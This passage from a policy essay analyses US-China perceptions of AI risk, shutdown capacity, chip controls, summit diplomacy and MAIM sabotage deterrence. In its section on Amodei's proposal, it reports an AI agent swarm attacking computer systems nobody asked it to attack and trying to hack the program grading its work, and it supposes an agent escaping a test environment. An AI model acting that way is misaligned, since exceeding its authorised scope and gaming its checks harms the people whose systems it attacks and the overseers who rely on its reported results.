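The third claim is that Chinese officials are confident they could switch off a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), first published in the New York Times, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. The state has unusual power over networks and companies inside its borders, so an official who has watched it use that power has some reason to feel safe.

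Official texts from 2026 show much less confidence. The *Qiushi* article says that traditional evaluation methods struggle to predict what advanced agents can do, and that the resulting risks spread across borders too quickly for any one country to manage. That is nearly the opposite of the claim. Chen's second risk does not fit the claim either, because an internet blackout in China would not shut down a hacker's model running on servers abroad.

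AI+ will also make it harder to justify shutting down an AI system. Suppose that a shutdown is sure to prevent a disaster, and that today it would do a thousandth as much harm as the disaster. Officials should then order one once the chance of disaster reaches 0.1%. If hospitals, banks and power grids later come to depend on similar systems, and a shutdown would do a twentieth as much harm as the disaster, officials would wait until the chance reached 5%, even though the state's legal power to order a shutdown would be the same. Regulators who rely on that power have an interest in limiting the harm a shutdown would do, which is in tension with the ministries' goal of 90% adoption.

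Outsiders can't easily tell how common this confidence is. Officials may express it in conversation because it reassures people, and warn about loss of control in print because Xi has told everyone to prevent it. A better test than officials' statements would be for regulators to rehearse shutting down a widely used agent and measure how long it takes and what else stops working.

### Who fits the evidence to the conclusion?

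Sheehan told Thompson that AGI has always been the reference point in the United States, where people fit each safety incident, and each big mathematical problem that AI solves, into a story about whether AGI is near. He thinks China's political leaders evaluate new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He adds that the Americans who worry about safety are not necessarily wrong, but that, unlike China's leaders, they have long been drawn towards their conclusion.

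Jervis thought that everyone fits new information to existing beliefs. Someone who has expected AGI for years will see it in every benchmark, and China's leaders have beliefs too. When Chen looked at Mythos, he saw hostile forces and endangered infrastructure, as one would expect from the head of a ministry whose job is to look for them. He also fitted the evidence to a conclusion, but a different one that most American safety researchers do not find very interesting.

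If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and stole data, an American researcher might ask whether models are learning to escape control, while a Chinese security official might ask who was behind it. Either question could be the right one. If the official sees a human culprit behind every escape, he or she will learn little about runaway AI, and the researcher may overlook a real culprit.

Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe, a view he says makes him an outlier. He cites the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, another developer, and remarks by other companies on earnings calls. He and Sheehan could easily both be right, because Sheehan was talking about political leaders and Chorzempa about companies. Xi could regard AI as a tool for making better factories while the people building it expect something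 much stranger. In that case, Chinese leaders might be almost as surprised by their own companies as by American ones.

The leaders' beliefs also change. In August 2024, Sheehan (2024) judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had already moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress. That description still fits the 2026 texts quite well, though their warnings are blunter.

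### Culture, chips and factories

Cultural explanations for these differences are popular. The Straits Times' report mentions the idea that Chinese tradition treats AI as part of nature, while Westerners are used to stories about the apocalypse. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about a utopia after AGI, such as Iain M. Banks's novels, and think they are now building that utopia. He called this "sort of a hot take".

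Qian prefers a material explanation, that each country's scientists imagine reaching AGI by building on the resources they already have. China has fewer powerful chips but an extensive supply chain for robots, while the United States has plenty of chips but less manufacturing.

Chinese scientists and executives disagree a good deal. If culture were decisive, they would mostly agree. State institutes explore robots, while software companies talk about models that train themselves. Official language also shifted between July and November, which is too fast for a centuries-old tradition to explain.

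The material explanation accounts better for the differences within China, since a company that sells software has different strengths from an institute surrounded by factories. It has more trouble explaining why Chinese companies talk more about recursive self-improvement than they used to, since they have been short of advanced chips since at least 2022. News from American companies may explain that change better, especially if Chorzempa is right that Chinese developers see themselves as followers. Like the cultural explanation, the material one can also be made to fit different outcomes. A shortage of chips might turn researchers towards robots, or equally towards software that trains models with fewer chips. One could test the explanation by watching a laboratory that suddenly gets many more chips. If its scientists lose interest in robots, that would support Qian's explanation.

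Culture may still affect how people receive warnings about AI. The Straits Times reports that many people in China find predictions of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. An official who feels this way could dismiss a correct argument because of who is making it. Qian sees a related danger on both sides. If each country bases its idea of AGI on what it already controls, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

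### How Beijing changed its mind about the climate

China's leaders came to take climate change seriously after once associating it with foreign pressure. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, treats that change as a guide to what might work for AI. He agrees that Chinese policymakers do not expect superintelligence soon, but thinks they could still take large-scale risks seriously.

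In the 1980s and 1990s, China's peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%, and blackouts were common. The government joined the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change at its founding in 1988, but it resisted binding limits on emissions and argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for it. Some Chinese commentators called climate change a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back.

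Chan puts the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies had spent four years studying what climate change would do to China, and they published the result in 2006. They found that it was already worsening droughts and threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. The danger now had Chinese victims, and Chinese agencies had measured it. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan, and the talk of conspiracy stopped. (Chan leaves open whether censors helped.)

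Chan argues that China was concerned about the climate, and did not only want energy security and an export industry. A country interested only in energy security, Chan says, would have kept burning coal, which China has in abundance, and would not work so hard to cut emissions from steel, cement and aluminium. This is a fair point, but officials could also have wanted to burn less coal to clean the air in Chinese cities.

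The comparison suggests that a Chinese report on runaway AI would influence Beijing more than an American one, and that an accident in a Chinese power grid would influence it more than either report. This fits what is known about Chen's standard of evidence. The comparison also suggests that the scientists' weakness could be temporary, since climate researchers too must have had little power before the government wanted to hear from them.

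In other ways AI is a harder case than climate change. Officials who took climate change seriously could back industries that sold solar panels and electric cars to the rest of the world. Not training a model creates no comparable business, although China might find one in testing and security. Agencies could also measure droughts for years, because droughts recur and gradually get worse, but there might be only a few ambiguous warnings before a serious loss of control over AI.

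The climate precedent was slow as well. In 2007, a year after the assessment came out, President Hu Jintao still said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries' priority was economic growth. The 2011 plan came about nine years after the agencies began their study. At that pace, a similar study of AI that began in 2026 would change the plan in about 2035. Beijing could move faster by starting with the work its own scientists and standards committee have already done. It could first ask the ministries responsible for AI+ what evidence would persuade them to miss a target.

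## How Washington and Beijing interpret each other's moves on AI

In September 2022, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech on technology policy that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the United States restricted chip sales to China. American officials later denied that the rules were meant to hold back China's economy, but a Chinese official who had read the speech had some reason to doubt them.

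Washington and Beijing each said their own trade controls protected national security and objected to the other's. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to protect its technological hegemony, and in December 2022 China took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 China stopped operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company, and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

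In October 2023 Washington extended its export controls to chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, had modified to fall just within the original limits. American officials thought they were closing a loophole. A Chinese official could have concluded that the Americans would tighten the limits whenever a company managed to comply with them.

AI has both civilian and military uses, as Kot stressed, so even designing a test of intentions is hard. For example, Washington could try to prove that it cares only about weapons by renting Chinese hospitals and shops computing power in data centres that Americans can inspect. But an inspector who watches a company train a model cannot tell whether the model will later plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, so even a government with purely military worries might refuse to rent out the computing power. Beijing has a similar difficulty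 because it cannot prove that a civilian buyer will stay civilian.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Chinese officials had to decide what ChatGPT meant for them after OpenAI released it in November 2022, although OpenAI did not offer it in China or intend the release as a message to Beijing. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules that would make companies responsible for what their chatbots wrote and require the output to reflect socialist values. Later that month the Politburo called for attention to both developing AGI and preventing risks. An American who saw only the part about AGI could have concluded that China was entering a race, although the Chinese term could also mean general-purpose AI.

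Washington had its own shock in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Donald Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Critics of the chip controls said the controls had failed, since DeepSeek had done so well with weaker chips. Supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the country needed them more than ever. They could cite DeepSeek's founder, who had complained that his problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. Both camps took the model as confirmation of what they already believed, as Jervis would have expected.

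In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In July it made a real concession by reversing that decision. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had offended senior Chinese officials.

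### The copying accusations

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

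Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An American official would therefore see the narrow gap as partly the result of theft, while a Chinese engineer could credit it to skill and dismiss the complaint as resentment.

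People usually cite such copying as a reason for tighter controls, but it also weakens a common objection to slowing down. A month before the accusation, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

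In an example with invented numbers, American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year, so they make six months' worth of progress.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | Chinese progress that year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 2 months |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 5 months |
| All | 6 months' worth | 8 months |

An official who believes that China has kept up mainly through distillation should be less afraid of an American slowdown than one who thinks Chinese laboratories would have kept up on their own, because copied progress would slow when American progress did. The table assumes that this would happen immediately, but Chinese companies could keep learning for a while from models already on sale.

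### Amodei's proposal

Four days after the accusation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

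He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Evaluators inside the companies.** Each leading developer gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
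3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want companies to stop training models, and he wrote that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead.

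Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei's essay also called for Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

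### "Fearmongering"

Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, responded to the Anthropic CEO's essay on Sunday 13 September. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

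Guo may have been objecting only to the demands about chips, and he did not say that AI was safe. In the framework it published that same day, a committee under China's internet regulator asked whether self-improving AI might escape human control, the first of Amodei's two worries. An American who heard only Guo might have concluded that Beijing thought the danger was imaginary.

The Chinese critics were right that Amodei wanted to keep America ahead, because he said so. They had less reason to think safety was a pretext. If Anthropic had only wanted to hold China back, it could have asked for chip controls without offering to open its own offices to inspectors. By November it had begun working with the inspectors, as Amodei wrote in the essay's sequel, and had accepted a delay in training its newest model.

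Trump himself had rejected a slowdown. Asked on Sunday whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, cites Reuters' account of the same remarks. Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" describing scenarios that would not happen, though he wanted guardrails. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, also wanted guardrails, but said Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety and that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

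Beijing therefore had to interpret conflicting messages from Amodei, who was frightened enough to want a slowdown, and Trump, who was not. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the essay, but neither they nor Amodei could commit the United States to anything. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention while safety risked being pushed aside. That fairly describes what Trump and Johnson had said, but it fits Amodei less well because he wanted both containment and safety.

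### Why an unequal pause is hard to accept

Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Kosygin had a similar complaint in 1967, because he thought the Americans wanted to limit missile defences while they were far ahead in missiles. The game described earlier can show how much an unequal starting point matters.

In that game, racing alone is worth 1 − 3p, where p is the chance of causing a disaster, and a shared pause between equals is worth 0.5. Suppose that a pause preserves the American lead, so that the United States still has an 80% chance of eventually winning and China has 20%. The pause is then worth 0.8 to one and 0.2 to the other:

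| Chance of winning after a shared pause | Prefers the pause to racing alone when p is above |
|---|---|
| 80% (United States) | 6.7% |
| 50% (evenly matched) | 16.7% |
| 20% (China) | 26.7% |

If both governments put the danger at 20%, Washington would want this pause and Beijing would not. Americans might then conclude that China is careless, although the two governments are equally worried. A fairer pause would be enough to persuade Beijing to join.

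Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will never agree to a pause that puts it permanently second. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries. The arithmetic gives him some support. If chip shortages left China with only a 60% chance of winning even when it raced alone and avoided disaster, it would accept the unequal pause once p exceeded about 15%.

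But a threat can also make losing seem worse to China. Suppose it convinces Beijing that a victorious United States would be hostile, so that coming second is worth −1 instead of 0. The threshold then rises from 15% to about 36%, which makes a deal harder to get. Whether Salib's plan would work depends on which effect is larger, and that depends on beliefs in Beijing that nobody in Washington can observe directly.

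In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home would not be enough without an agreement with China. In Part 2, Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and he called a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

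### The Washington summit

President Xi Jinping came to Washington on 24 September for his first state visit to the United States in 11 years. American officials had already announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. On the second day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That evening, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

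Beijing did not comment at first, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), the state news agency's account of the leaders' tea that Friday, does not mention AI at all. On Saturday the Chinese government confirmed both measures in its own words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions:

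| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts agree on the substance but use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration calls all AI "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government kept writing "AI". Either Xi was being polite or the White House overstated what he had said.

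The difference in names could matter when something goes wrong. A channel limited to "superintelligence" in its usual sense would exclude nearly every incident so far. If a Chinese company's ordinary coding agent broke into an American hospital's network, one official might think the channel covered it and another might consider it too minor to mention. An American official who heard nothing could then suspect a cover-up. The governments could prevent this by listing examples of what each must report.

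Washington and Beijing could also use the channel for routine messages about minor incidents. Officials would then learn what a normal report looks like and how long the other side takes to answer. If the governments used the channel only in a crisis, they would have no record of ordinary months to compare with the alarming ones, a problem the KGB had in the 1980s.

In public, Xi sounded more worried about AI than Trump did. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. This is the opposite of the common American view that the United States is cautious and China is reckless. But Xi's statement commits him to very little, and Chinese officials also use "control" to mean the Party's control of information. Trump, too, was speaking to a political audience. Still, his remarks give Beijing a reason to expect the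 United States to race whatever China does, and if Beijing expects that, it has little reason to hold back.

### Shenzhen

On 12 November the two governments were still developing the incident channel and planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug.

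BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed how to define it.

The Chinese account is more modest. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It does not mention joint guardrails. Xinhua did report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so it was not routinely leaving out agreements. Perhaps the leaders agreed that guardrails would be a good idea but did not settle on any, and each side then described the conversation differently.

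EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might constrain AI. This does not quite contradict the talk of guardrails, because he may be willing to make a deal with one rival but not to accept rules from everyone else. China has been calling for a global framework. A Chinese official might take Trump's refusal as proof that he wants no limits, and an American might suspect that China wants global rules because it expects to influence them.

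Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new curbs would test the truce. The timing could have been a deliberate show of strength, or the commerce department may have finished its work without much thought for the president's schedule. Chinese officials could easily assume that the department was following orders, as the rival governments in Samoa assumed about each other's agents. If the timing was accidental, American officials should have told them so.

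### Is China racing to AGI?

Much of American policy rests on the belief that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes that belief in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He and others consider the story of a race to AGI misleading and trace it partly to lobbying by companies that benefit from it. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free access to data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work.

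Companies can profit from the claim that China is racing, but their lobbying does not settle whether the claim is true. Their commercial interests also differ, and Nvidia has lobbied to sell China more chips. The lobbying is a good reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to gain.

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic made the case for staying ahead of China in AI. The paper describes one possible future in which the United States has a commanding lead in 2028, and another in which China is level with it and authoritarian governments shape how the world uses AI. Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories' models were not far behind in intelligence. It singled out the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Someone who fears what the Party would do with powerful AI has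 a reason for caution even if Chinese leaders are not racing to AGI.

Critics object to Anthropic's certainty. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on China to religious doctrine, with unquestioned beliefs and no consideration of evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* similarly complains that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and so makes a conflict more likely.

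Some of the disagreement comes from the word "racing". If it means that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, the evidence is good, since the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have said so. If it means that the Chinese state is putting its resources into getting there first, the evidence is much weaker. A government in a sprint would probably gather the country's best chips in one or two laboratories and take every foreign chip it could get. China's AI+ programme spreads the technology across the economy, and in 2025 regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Officials who thought that AGI was two years away and would decide everything should have been glad of fourth-best chips. (Officials who expected a contest lasting decades might still have turned them down, to protect China's own chipmakers.)

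"Racing" can also mean that China would keep going whatever the United States did. This meaning matters most for a pause, but there is almost no evidence on whether China would keep going, because the American government has never offered to pause. Caution is still reasonable, because Chinese companies already have the ambition and Beijing could order a sprint later even if it isn't in one today. But people can plan for that possibility without claiming that it has already happened.

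### Spiral or deterrence?

Believers in the spiral model, who would point to Chinese fear, and believers in the deterrence model, who would point to Chinese ambition, can each explain most of what has happened since 2022:

| American move | What followed | Spiral reading | Deterrence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | Controls on metals, more money for Chinese chips | Fear led China to retaliate | China would have built up its chip industry anyway |
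| Easier sales of the H20, 2025 | Regulators discouraged purchases | China still feared dependence | China took the offer as weakness and held out for better chips |
| New curbs, November 2026 | Xi called for coordination on safety | China may retaliate later | Firmness made China cooperative |

The size of China's state chip fund gives a rough idea of how much the 2022 controls changed. The government raised about 139 billion yuan for it in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. China was already funding its chip industry eight years before the controls, which supports the deterrence model. But the second round was about 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second, so the controls may have sped up a programme already under way. Three figures can't establish this, particularly as the United States had begun restricting sales to individual Chinese companies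 such as Huawei before the second round.

The H20 episode fits neither model well. A frightened government should have found the concession somewhat reassuring, and an opportunist should have bought the chips while asking for better ones. A simpler explanation is that Lutnick had told the Chinese the sale would make them dependent. Xi's mild tone in Shenzhen is also hard to interpret. A tight spiral would have produced an angry reply to the new curbs, but Xi may have held back because he was the host and both countries wanted to keep a trade truce due to expire in January.

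More revealing evidence would come from moves for which the two models predict different Chinese responses. Selling China better chips is a risky test because it would strengthen a hostile rival. Other offers would reassure China without giving it much power. For instance, Washington could announce chip rules well before a summit, explain what would lead it to lift them, or tell Beijing about an incident at an American company before the press reports it. The spiral model predicts that China would gradually respond in kind, perhaps by reporting incidents of its own, while the deterrence model predicts that it would accept the information, offer none and ask for something larger.

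Chinese records would be better still, since minutes of a meeting in which officials raised the chip budget would show whether they discussed American threats or an opportunity. But historians may have to wait decades for such records, and the Soviet interviews show that memory is an unreliable substitute. For now, analysts could compare Chinese sectors hit by American controls with similar sectors that were not. If spending rose equally in both, the controls probably did not cause the rise.

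Lifland's plan would produce evidence of how China responds much sooner. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Believers in deterrence will object that China would use the pause to catch up. If China kept to its present pace, a two-month pause would shorten an eight-month US lead by at most two months. That loss may be acceptable for the sake of learning how China responds, but two months is very little time to negotiate anything.

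The plan also depends on recognising whether China is determined to race. China might refuse foreign inspectors because it means to cheat or because, like Khrushchev, it has embarrassing weaknesses to hide. It might keep building data centres to train larger models or to run shopping assistants. Soviet officers who did not believe that the Americans had given up germ weapons could explain away every empty laboratory, and an American who is sure that China is racing could likewise read every ambiguous sign as evidence of it. Before the pause began, its supporters and opponents in Washington would have to agree on which Chinese actions during those two months would change their minds.

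## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that believes its rival is racing towards superintelligence can race too, try to negotiate, or threaten to sabotage the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on such threats. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They named the system mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff between the nuclear superpowers.

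Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, so no state tries. Hendrycks and his colleagues thought the leading powers were already roughly in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. In a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagined Beijing on the verge of building AI that could keep improving itself. They thought Washington might reasonably threaten sabotage whether or not Beijing could control that AI, and that Chinese or Russian leaders might reason the same way about an American project.

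### What each side has to believe

The proposal combines several claims, and a government could accept some and doubt the rest. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into three claims that lead to two conclusions. For judging whether two rivals would understand each other, four beliefs matter:

1. An AI project could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, or could escape its owner's control.
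2. Rivals can see how close the project is to that point.
3. Both sides know how far a project may go before its rivals act.
4. The rivals are able and willing to carry out the threat.

If a developer is 80% confident of each of these, and its doubts are independent, it should be only 41% confident of all four.

The developer could think dominance is a fantasy and still stop, as long as it knows that its rival believes in dominance and will act. But people who find an idea absurd often doubt that others sincerely believe it, as American officials doubted that Soviet fears of attack were sincere.

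A developer's AI progress is hard to observe. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's pace, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

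Even the original proposal is vague about how far a rival can go before provoking sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes a passage from it which says both that states will not sit by while a rival races towards a "strategic monopoly" and that superpowers will not accept "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A country could suffer a large disadvantage long before anyone had a monopoly, and some Chinese officials may think that American chip controls already aim at one.

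Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, also doubts the threat is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A supporter of MAIM could reply that delaying the most advanced project might be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual threats would slow both countries, but think it implausible that the threats would halt progress permanently. A state would then have to decide, perhaps more than once, whether a delay was worth the risk of war.

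Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to address these problems in advance by making it common knowledge that they are ready to sabotage a rival's project, explaining how their responses would escalate, and being more open about their own AI projects.

### When the estimates differ

Suppose a state believes there is a 30% chance that a rival's AI project will cause it a loss of 100, because the rival will either use the AI to dominate it or lose control of the AI. The state's expected loss is 30. If sabotage is certain to work and would cause the state a loss of 20, including the risk of retaliation, the state expects to lose less by attacking. The same is true whenever it puts the chance above 20%.

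The developer puts the chance at 5%. By that estimate, the state would lose 20 by attacking and avoid an expected loss of only 5, so the developer takes the threat for a bluff. It continues the project and is surprised when the state attacks. The developer may then conclude that the state is an aggressor that never needed a reason to attack.

The table shows what happens if each developer assumes that its rival shares its own estimate, a form of mirror-imaging:

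| Developer's estimate | Rival's estimate | What the developer expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | No attack | The project continues |
| 5% | 30% | No attack | A surprise attack |
| 30% | 5% | An attack | It stops, hides or hurries, although no attack was coming |
| 30% | 30% | An attack | The threat works, if the developer stops |

The surprise attack can happen whichever side is mistaken. If the true chance is 5%, the state has overestimated the developer's progress and attacked unnecessarily. If it is 30%, the developer has underestimated its own progress, perhaps because its engineers see every failed experiment, while foreign analysts see the new data centres and the spending. Afterwards, each side could still believe it was right, because the attack stopped the project that would have shown which one was.

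A state's opinion of its own progress also affects whether it has a reason to attack. Suppose both governments see a 40% chance that one of their countries will come to dominate the other. A country that thinks it is behind, and gives its rival three-quarters of that chance, sees a 30% chance of losing and has a reason to attack, while one that thinks it is ahead, and gives its rival a quarter of it, sees a 10% chance and has none. If each thinks the other is ahead, both have a reason to attack, even though at least one of them is wrong. If each thinks itself ahead, neither will attack, but each may expect an attack from a rival it imagines to be desperate.

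Mazarr thinks neither country is close to this kind of desperation. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts, by most accounts, expect a slower contest.

Two governments with the same intelligence about an AI project can disagree about how likely it is to let the government developing it overcome the other's nuclear forces. Suppose both give the project a 60% chance of producing superintelligence. If the rival government thinks superintelligence would have a one-in-two chance of overcoming its nuclear forces, it puts the overall risk at 30%. If the developing government thinks the chance is one in twelve, it puts the risk at 5%. Inspecting the data centre would not bring these estimates closer, because the governments disagree about nuclear strategy.

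The state could tell the developer that it sees a 30% chance. But a state that privately thought the chance was 5% might say the same thing, since a successful bluff would slow its rival. Visible preparations would be more convincing but also more dangerous. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. NATO's Able Archer exercise carried a similar risk of being misread.

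A threat may even make the project more attractive. If a developer learns that its rival would risk war over superintelligence, it might wonder whether superintelligence is worth more than it had thought.

### Doubts about decisive strategic advantage

James Fearon, a political scientist who studies why wars start, argues in a collection from RAND and Perry World House that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even with very advanced AI (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that AI would let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop every missile fired in return. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut its computers off from outside networks and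 find other ways to deliver bombs. So even a country with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

Mazarr's doubts are about timing, because he expects superintelligence to emerge over many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. AI might make a scientific discovery quickly, but people would still have to check it, and factories would still have to make any resulting products. No single moment would then give one country an absolute advantage. The acceleration of research at Anthropic is some evidence against a long transition, but it does little to weaken Mazarr's point about factories.

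Fearon's argument seems the stronger of the two, because it would still hold if progress were fast. An attacker must be nearly certain of destroying every weapon, since the defender needs only a few to survive. But a government might hesitate to stake its survival on a prediction about a technology that nobody has seen. His argument also does little to reassure a state that fears the developer will lose control of its AI.

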